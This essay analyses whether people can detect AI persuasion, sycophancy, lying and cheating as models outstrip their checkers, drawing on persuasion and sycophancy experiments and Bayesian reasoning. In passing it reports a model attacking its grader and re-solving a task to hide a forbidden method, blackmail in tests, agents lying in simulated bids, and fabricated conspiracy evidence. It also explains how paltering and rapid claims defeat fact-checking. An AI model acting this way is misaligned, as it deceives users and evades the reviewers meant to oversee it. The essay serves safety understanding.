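# Superhuman skill at familiar vices: can people still catch persuasion, flattery, lying and cheating by AI?

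## Familiar vices, superhuman skill and what it takes to check for them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote, and much of their bad conduct looks human. They flatter users, oversell unfinished work, lie, and cheat on tests. People already have defences against such conduct, including auditors, referees and folk wisdom, and some people who think about AI safety find that reassuring. But those defences developed against humans, who generally deceive about as well as other humans notice deception. It is much less clear how well the same defences would work against a system far more skilled at these vices than any person.

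Suppose a woman shows a business plan to two acquaintances who both want her favour. The first tells her it is the best plan he has ever read, but he said the same about a worse one last month, and she sees through him immediately. The second takes the plan home overnight, queries the rent estimate, suggests a later launch, and tells her the rest is sound, though he knows it isn't. She can't tell that the second man is flattering her, and her long experience of flatterers doesn't help, because he did exactly what an honest friend would have done with a good plan.

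The second man is an old problem. In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend", trans. Frank Cole Babbitt, 1927), Plutarch says the flatterer to fear is the one "who does not seem to flatter and will not admit that he does so". He had little interest in the hangers-on at a rich man's table, because anyone can recognize them. The dangerous flatterer is sober and busy, and he imitates frankness because he knows that people take it for a sign of friendship.

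The woman knows that flattery exists and what it consists of, but she cannot tell that this particular piece of advice is an instance of it. The second man's conduct is not legible to her, meaning that nothing she can observe reveals what it is or that it is wrong.

Flattery, lying and cheating are familiar vices, bad conduct that people already know from one another. An alien failure has no counterpart in human conduct, so people would not think to look for it, but it may still be easy to spot once it appears. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives the example of a model that is as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. No sane adult would make the goat mistake, but any of them would catch it. People can therefore easily catch a strange kind of failure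 and still miss an ordinary one.

Schneier and Sanders also argue that, to the extent that AI systems err as humans do, people can check them with the safeguards they already use against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospitals count surgical instruments, and bookkeepers enter everything twice. Their argument is about mistakes, though, and a flatterer, unlike a tired surgeon who leaves a clamp behind, is trying to fool someone. How well he does depends on the capability gap, meaning how much better he is at the task than whoever checks him.

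### Where the vices come from

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text is full of sales patter, excuses, bluffs and flattery, and a model that predicts it well can also produce it. Companies then train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score sample answers and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

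Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the training data fit two targets equally well: doing what is helpful, and doing whatever makes the human say it was helpful. Because raters like to hear that they are right, training towards their approval produces sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear through agreement, praise or validation. When the score comes from an automatic test instead of a person, the corresponding vice is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the task is scored instead of doing it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, speculated in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that much current misbehaviour has one root, which he calls apparent-success-seeking.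 By this he means that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of everything else.

Feedback also affects how skilful the vice becomes. Raters mark flattery down when they notice it and up when they don't, so training probably weeds out clumsy flattery and keeps the skilful kind, without anybody intending it.

### Four ways to check

The woman with the business plan can start with direct inspection, which means reading the advice and judging it herself. This is enough for dealing with the first man but useless against the second.

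She can also wait and do an outcome check, which compares what the adviser told her with what turned out to be true or what happened. However persuasive he is, he can pass this check reliably only by giving advice that works, and then she has little to complain about. The drawback is that the answer may come too late. Plutarch wanted people to test a friend before the time of need, as they would a coin, because finding out in the middle of a crisis is no use. Many questions also never get a clear answer, since sound plans can fail and bad ones can succeed by luck.

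Experimenters avoid the wait by using tasks with a ground truth, a correct answer that they know independently of the system. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a simulated tender. Researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and elsewhere told each AI agent what its product could do and what the customer needed, then had the agents bid for the contract. The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and in 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and American models gave similar results. The researchers could count the falsehoods because they had the real product details, which a customer who saw only the bids would lack.

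An aggregate check measures many acts together, usually against a control group or a human baseline, but does not show whether any particular act was bad. If the second man has approved nineteen of the last twenty plans he saw, and disinterested readers approved eight of the same twenty, something is wrong with his approvals. The woman still does not know whether his approval of her plan was one of the bad ones. Experiments on AI persuasion work this way, comparing people who talked to the system with people who did not.

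The last option, an internal check, looks at the system's written reasoning or internal activity instead of its output, which people can barely do with one another. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an investigator can read it. Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a statement is false. Training a probe requires examples already labelled true or false, so this check still depends on people knowing the truth in some cases. A probe that works on those cases may or may not work on lies that people can't identify themselves.

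Reading a model's reasoning works as a check only if the reasoning stays readable. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems* (September 2026), the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had begun to use a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's written reasoning less faithful and harder to monitor. The same report said the problem had not yet shown up in practice in OpenAI's new model, Astra.

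### What a perfect imitation does to the evidence

A little probability theory makes the woman's position exact. In its odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

> odds of vice after the evidence = prior odds of vice × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the checker believed before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the vice is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conduct is honest.

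Suppose the woman starts with a 10% suspicion that any given adviser is flattering her, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a flatterer is nine times as likely as an honest adviser to give gushing praise. If she gets such praise, the likelihood ratio of 9 changes the odds to 9 to 9, and her suspicion rises to 50%. The second man's advice is careful and mildly critical. If an honest adviser would have been just as likely to write it, the ratio is 1 and her suspicion stays at 10%. Rereading the advice does not help, and neither does showing it to a cleverer friend, unless the friend can see a difference that she missed.

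A misleading sign of honesty can be worse than no sign at all. Plutarch remarked that flatterers often outdo friends in services and courtesies. Suppose the woman takes one such courtesy as a sign of honesty and believes that honest advisers show it three times as often as flatterers do. She then uses a ratio of one third, which lowers the odds that her adviser is a flatterer to 1 to 27. Her suspicion drops from 10% to below 4%, so she trusts him more than she would a stranger. But if flatterers have learned to show the courtesy three times as often as honest people, the true ratio is 3, and her suspicion should have risen to 25%.

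Familiarity with the vice can raise her prior. If she has learned that half of the people who want something from her will flatter her, she starts at 50%, and a perfect imitation leaves her there. She has become warier, but she is just as wary of her honest friends as of flatterers. Plutarch compared this problem to sorting wheat from wild seeds of the same size and shape. A finer or coarser sieve doesn't separate them, because either both pass through or neither does.

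Because she is familiar with flattery, she also knows to check whose interest the praise serves and what he told other people. This helps a lot if there is something to find. But the ratio depends on how much more often flatterers produce the evidence than friends do, and knowing about flattery does not by itself increase that ratio.

The same arithmetic explains why aggregate checks can work where inspection fails. A piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.2 is nearly worthless by itself, but twelve independent pieces multiply to about 8.9, almost as much as the gushing praise. Over enough cases, even a slight imperfection reveals the flatterer. If each piece has a ratio of exactly 1, though, adding more doesn't help, because the product is still 1.

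### How much comfort to take

The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* makes the full case for the reassuring view. It argues that older fears about AI were about a different kind of machine, one that pursues a fixed objective and is indifferent to human norms. Language models absorb those norms from text, and later training selects among tendencies that are already there. When such models fail, the essay argues, they fail like people under pressure, with "bluffing, corner-cutting, sycophancy, concealment, and overclaiming". It holds that the remedies that work for people also apply to models: clearer specifications, better review, better incentives, and a culture (including a training culture) that rewards honest reports of partial failure.

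As evidence for the diagnosis, the author cites work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. They also traced such patterns to pre-training. The author interprets the misdeeds of Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026, the same way. After a grading model rejected its submission on a coding task, Mythos tried to attack the grader. In rare cases, it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

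That last case is entirely human, and any teacher will recognise it. It also shows a weakness of ordinary review, because the second solution was meant to give the reviewer something clean to look at. Incentives and culture can make the vice rarer, but only review provides evidence about whether it occurred in a particular case, and only while the reviewer can tell the difference. Incentives also depend on review, since nobody can reward honest reports without knowing which ones are honest. The author concedes that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not a saint for that reason. The author also claims no more than the record supports, and writes that the present state of affairs may not last.

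Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told Reuters that he did not think the Chinese agents in the report were especially dangerous at present, but that as agents improve, "their misbehaviours become more competent and therefore harder for humans to respond to". This can be true even if every misbehaviour stays recognisably human. Noticing the misbehaviour may not be enough either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses systems that aim at reward or at success on the task in hand. It says people will probably notice their misconduct at first, but warns that it might never look bad enough to make anyone much more careful.

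People who agree that today's models behave rather well can still disagree about this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* praises current models but expresses serious worry. It argues that alignment would be relatively easy if it only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. The main question is therefore whether people will still be able to detect the vices, which doesn't follow from the vices being human ones.

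A deeper disagreement concerns motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training amplifies whatever impulses happen to score well, rather than instilling the goal its designers intended, much as evolution gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts but no understanding of winter. They think a superintelligent system with many such impulses would pursue something worthless from a human point of view and cause human extinction as a side effect. On this account, even sycophancy, familiar as it looks, is one of these impulses. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* they compare a language model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar while staying sober.

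Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he replied to them, accepts much of this. He thinks alien motives are harder to predict because people can't easily tell how they will apply in a new case. But he doesn't think this makes human-like motives safe. If a system optimises extremely hard for some long-term outcome, even small flaws in human-like motives are a problem, because a hard enough search finds cases where the system's goal differs from what people wanted. He proposes avoiding such systems and aiming for ones that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. In those systems, a rule against lying works as a filter on actions, and it can be slightly wrong without causing disaster.

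Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produces honest behaviour in every test but not in certain other cases. He reasonably points out that schmonesty may also produce honest behaviour in the cases that matter. But both AIs pass the tests, so the tests can't distinguish them. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the second flatterer, though here the hidden motive is alien rather than a familiar vice.

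This suggests a stronger claim than Mallen's: a large enough capability gap makes familiar and alien failures equally hard to catch. A checker who knows to look for flattery will find no sign of it if it is flawless, while an alien failure may leave plenty of signs that nobody is looking for. She might still have a higher prior for the familiar vice, but familiarity would no longer help her tell which systems have it. The claim is false if some check on familiar vices keeps a likelihood ratio well above 1 however skilled the system becomes.

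## Persuasion: AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Persuasion is a vice only when it misleads people. A doctor who talks a patient into finishing her antibiotics and a fraudster who talks her out of her savings are both persuading her, but only the fraudster is misleading her. Persuasion makes a good first case because researchers have measured the capability gap directly, by hiring some very good human persuaders and comparing them with AI systems. They also asked listeners whether their conversation partner had lied, and compared the answers with a fact-check of what the partner said.

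### The contests

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

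In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is the difference between this group and the participants who talked with a persuader.

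The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They started with 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Then they ran a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to compete, and 87 of those invited took part. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. In the third experiment, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took on the same task. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

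| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the ordinary recruits did, but no individual human matched the AI. In the first two experiments, the best human moved people an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

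For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. (The comparable lead before coaching was 6.0. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

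Participants can move a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got somewhat more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

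Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is less reassuring when the persuader needs only a brief effect. A campaign that reaches voters in the final week needs the effect to last only a few days, and a fundraiser asking for a card number needs even less time. It is also unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

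### How the AI wins

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing more. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. A longer reply has room for more facts, or at least more statements that sound like facts. Over a whole conversation, the AI made about 37 checkable claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that groups that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners moved, when counted on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 is as big a step as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

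That is only a correlation, but the second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers made some AI systems write messages about as short as the debaters' and delayed each reply for about as long as a debater would have taken. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. Listeners' ratings of how strongly the restricted AI argued and how much it taught them both dropped by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them dropped only about half as much.

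The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims, bringing them to between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have had some advantage that a count of claims doesn't capture. The researchers also changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

It is also unclear why extra claims persuade. Each one might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may take the number of arguments itself as a sign of a strong case.

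Debaters use the term "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish, for burying an opponent under more assertions than anyone could answer. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson applies it to chatbots in a column that Investor.bg reported in *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*. She was writing about an earlier study, which AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes as covering 19 models and more than 76,000 participants. When the researchers prompted one OpenAI model to pack its answers with information, it became more persuasive, but its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. A listener who recognizes the tactic from televised debates still has to work out whether the claims are sound.

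### Whether listeners notice

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether listeners felt more deceived when their partners got more wrong, as they would if they could sense falsehood. An automated system checked the factual claims in the conversations against the web, and listeners separately said how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between inaccuracy and feeling deceived was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

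By a rough calculation, a listener's suspicion is very weak evidence that their partner was inaccurate. If suspicion and inaccuracy follow a joint normal distribution, a listener who feels more deceived than most has about a 52% chance of having had a partner who was less accurate than most. The suspicion has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. It would take about 35 independent, suspicious listeners to match the ratio of 9 for gushing praise in the case of the woman with the business plan.

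The true correlation could well be higher than 0.05. An inaccurate claim need not be a lie, and a listener who spotted one might have taken it for an honest mistake. The automated fact-checker also makes errors, which would push the measured correlation towards zero. But even a correlation of 0.3 would give a ratio of only about 1.5, so the true figure would have to be very much higher than 0.05 before anyone could rely on the feeling.

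Looking things up works better, but it takes time. If finding a source and reading the relevant part takes two minutes per claim, checking 37 claims takes 74 minutes, more than five times as long as the 14-minute conversation. At five minutes per claim, it takes just over three hours. Checking an elite debater's three to five claims takes six to ten minutes at the faster rate. Nobody could check all 37 claims during the conversation, because they would have only 23 seconds for each, and they would also have about 1,900 words to read.

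The AI defeated direct inspection by making claims faster than a person can check them. This doesn't take great skill at lying, and current systems already do it easily.

### Misleading on purpose

The AI systems in those experiments were instructed to provide information. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI is instructed to mislead. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence. A web-based fact-check rated about 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

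The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised participants' belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with safeguards, and the results were similar (11.9 points up and 12.9 down). One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

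Participants in these two experiments thought the AI arguing for the conspiracy had better arguments and was more collaborative, and they did not find it noticeably more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest it may have benefited from agreeing with something the participant already half believed, which is close to flattery. Across all four experiments combined, the ratings leaned slightly the other way, so the finding on ratings looks less solid than the effect on belief.

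Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants also wrote mock social media posts. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points among those who heard the case against it. Among those who heard the case for it, the share rose by no more than 9 points with any of the models, and none of those rises was statistically clear. People seem to be more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they privately believe.

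Frequent AI users shifted their views less than others did, whether the AI argued for the conspiracy theory or against it. This gives them some protection against being misled, but they also learn less from an AI that is right.

In the most encouraging result, a second AI conversation after the first experiment's sessions rebutted the false claims, and belief dropped by 19.2 points, to somewhat below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% on the aircraft theory finished at 10%. But these participants had help that people outside an experiment rarely get. They received a written notice that the AI might have used false information, and the correcting AI had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions. Because the correction came after someone had already identified the deception, it is weak evidence of whether the participants would have noticed it themselves.

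In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues also tried prevention by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in conspiracies by 11.0 points when arguing against them, almost the same as without the instruction, but its effect when arguing for them fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. The fourth experiment tested newer models without that instruction, and their results varied a lot. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and lowered belief by 14.0 points even when prompted to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points. Of those three, Claude persuaded people the most and made the fewest false claims (41%, compared with more than 80% for the others).

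The remaining 4.6 points matter for detection because GPT-4o achieved them by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. With the truth-only instruction, false claims fell from 23% of the total to 6%, but GPT-4o still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false.

Fact-checking does much less against paltering (misleading people with true statements) than against invention. Suppose a listener spends two minutes checking each of five randomly chosen claims and never makes a mistake. When GPT-4o is allowed to invent evidence, she has about a 73% chance of finding at least one falsehood if it is promoting a conspiracy theory, and about a 21% chance if it is arguing against one. Finding a falsehood is therefore about 3.5 times as likely when GPT-4o is promoting the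 theory, which makes the check well worth ten minutes. When GPT-4o is instructed to use only true claims, the chances are about 26% and 18%, and the ratio drops to 1.4.

### How a truthful prosecutor steers a rational judge

Even a very careful listener can be unsafe when nobody tells her anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

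The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run, but he has to report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Out of 100 defendants, his best choice of investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. That just reaches her threshold for conviction, so she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

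She starts at odds of 3 to 7, the incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and she ends at 1 to 1. She has made no mistake, but she now decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. Only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation. As Kamenica and Gentzkow explain, Bayes' rule fixes only the average of her beliefs. She is at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, which averages to the original 30%, and the prosecutor can arrange her beliefs around that average however he likes.

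The judge at least knows how the evidence was selected, while someone chatting with an AI doesn't know what it left out. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats this kind of persuasion as a search problem, in which the task is to determine whether some subset of the available true facts would raise the listener's belief above a chosen threshold.

Suppose twenty independent facts bear on a question, ten on each side, and each would double the odds in favor of its side. Together they cancel out. An advocate who mentions only five facts from one side takes a trusting listener from even odds to 32 to 1, or 97% confidence, without saying anything false. A listener who expects advocates to do this whichever side is right should stay at even odds. That protects her if she knows she is talking to an advocate, but it doesn't help her find the missing facts. An advocate who knows more facts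 also has far more selections to choose from, about a thousand with ten facts and about a trillion with forty. A system that knows far more than its listener, and searches better, is more likely to find a selection that persuades her.

### Manipulation and the law

People usually separate acceptable from unacceptable influence by distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes this distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). In his account, persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation gets around that process by deceiving them.

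Fabricated evidence about aircraft is clearly manipulation by this standard. Other cases are harder to classify. Someone who palters gives reasons that each hold up when inspected but together create a false impression. A listener who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes could inspect each one in principle, but doesn't have time to. Whether a reason is open to inspection depends partly on how much time the listener has, so a persuader who talks fast enough can prevent inspection while technically meeting the standard.

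The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some forms of manipulation outright. The text of Article 5(1)(a), as artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and also "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Using such techniques is not enough to break the law, though. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, explains that the conditions are cumulative, so a case fails if any one of them is missing. Somebody bringing a case would have to prove that:

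1. someone placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it;
2. the system deployed subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. the aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
4. they therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
5. this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

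The April 2023 draft set out in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) already included the requirement of significant harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. That makes a case easier to bring because nobody has to prove what a language model intended, although lawyers can still argue over the word "purposefully".

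The two sets of experiments would meet different conditions of the Act. Costello and colleagues wrote a prompt that invited the model to invent evidence, which would be very strong proof of a deceptive technique. But they mostly measured beliefs, and the Act requires a decision and significant harm. In the donation experiment people did make a decision, but it is hard to see significant harm in giving an extra 21 pence. The instructions also called for concrete facts about the charity, so anyone alleging paltering would have to persuade a court that selecting true facts counts as manipulative or deceptive.

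The fourth condition may be the hardest to prove. A control group can show that an AI raised donations on average, but not which donors would otherwise have kept their money. The Act refers to groups as well as individuals, so statistical evidence may count for something. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions, which had been enforceable since 2 August 2025. If a case is brought, the useful evidence will probably be prompts, logs and controlled tests. The people targeted would make poor witnesses, because their sense of being lied to had little to do with what their partners got wrong.

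### Outside the laboratory

Simon doubts that these laboratory results will turn into much real influence. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than changing their minds in a conversation. The experimenters paid people to sit and talk, whereas a campaign has to reach them while they are doing something else. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of that size would not obviously transform politics.

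In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives a best guess that AI is currently somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, running mass campaigns and capturing attention, as well as arguing in a chat window. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in what the article calls contrived set-ups, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be achieving in the world. Linch also objects that people who give away fractions of a pound in a survey may behave differently when larger sums are at stake.

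Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their listeners had volunteered, and the persuaders were strangers to them, whereas a friend or a family doctor might do better than either a canvasser or an AI. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text. Since the AI's advantage came largely from speed, a canvasser able to paste in prepared paragraphs could probably have closed some of the gap.

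These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems already out-persuade professionals everywhere. But Linch's main argument assumes that persuasion is visible when it happens, and that assumption is less safe if listeners can't tell when someone is misleading them. A shift of a few points that mostly disappeared within months would also be hard to spot in an election result. Linch holds the view with moderate uncertainty and offers some evidence against it, including two tests based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written in the style of the forum, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile of real users. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and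 a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Linch considers that study unethical but more realistic for that very reason, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't seek an ethics committee's approval. The study also suggests that getting people's attention is not always the obstacle, since the forum's users had come looking for an argument. People who ask a chatbot about a vaccine or a candidate are also already paying attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and some of those conversations are about politics.

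## Flattery: advice that users take to be objective

The AI systems in the persuasion experiments had to move people away from their own views. Flattery is easier, since it only requires telling people that they were already right. Chatbots have many opportunities to flatter. Surveys suggest that nearly a third of American teenagers have had "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice.

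### More approval than people give

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. It studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with any factual claim. For example, a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting her.

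The researchers used three sets of prompts. One had 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from Reddit or a newspaper-style advice columnist. Another had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was. The last had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto documents for a university.

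On the requests for advice, people approved of what the user had done or planned in 39% of the replies that openly took a side. The models approved in 87% on average, more than twice as often, and even the least approving model did so in 77%. On the Reddit posts, the models judged the poster not to be at fault 51% of the time, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. Cheng and colleagues summarise the comparison with humans as "49% more often", but this seems to be a gap in percentage points.

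Most replies didn't openly take a side, and the researchers left those out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full counts in a preprint of the same title. People openly disapproved in 19% of all their replies, while the models did so in only 2% to 7%. Much of the models' flattery was therefore a failure to object, which is hard to notice in a single reply.

The human score on the Reddit posts is 0% by design, because the researchers chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster. Even an impartial adviser would sometimes disagree with the forum and so score above zero. But 51% is a lot of disagreement, and the result held up when the researchers used judgments from paid online workers instead of the forum's.

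It also means that a model's approval is very weak evidence that the user was right. Suppose a model clears everyone who is in the right and 51% of those who are in the wrong. A user who is in the right is then just under twice as likely to be cleared as one who is in the wrong. If she started out 50% confident that she was right, the model's approval should raise her confidence to about 66%. Approval from a friend who also clears everyone in the right, but only 10% of those in the wrong, should raise it to about 91%.

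### What the approval did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either approved of what they had done or sided with the forum against them.

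In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The approving version endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models did when given the same conversations.

The table shows how much the approving replies shifted people's ratings compared with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7. "Repair" covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

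| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | 2.04 (62%) | 1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 (43%) | 1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 (25%) | 0.49 (10%) |

Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% who had read an approving one. Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% better.

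The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from approval making people more sure of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues say people often took neutral replies as tacit approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design.

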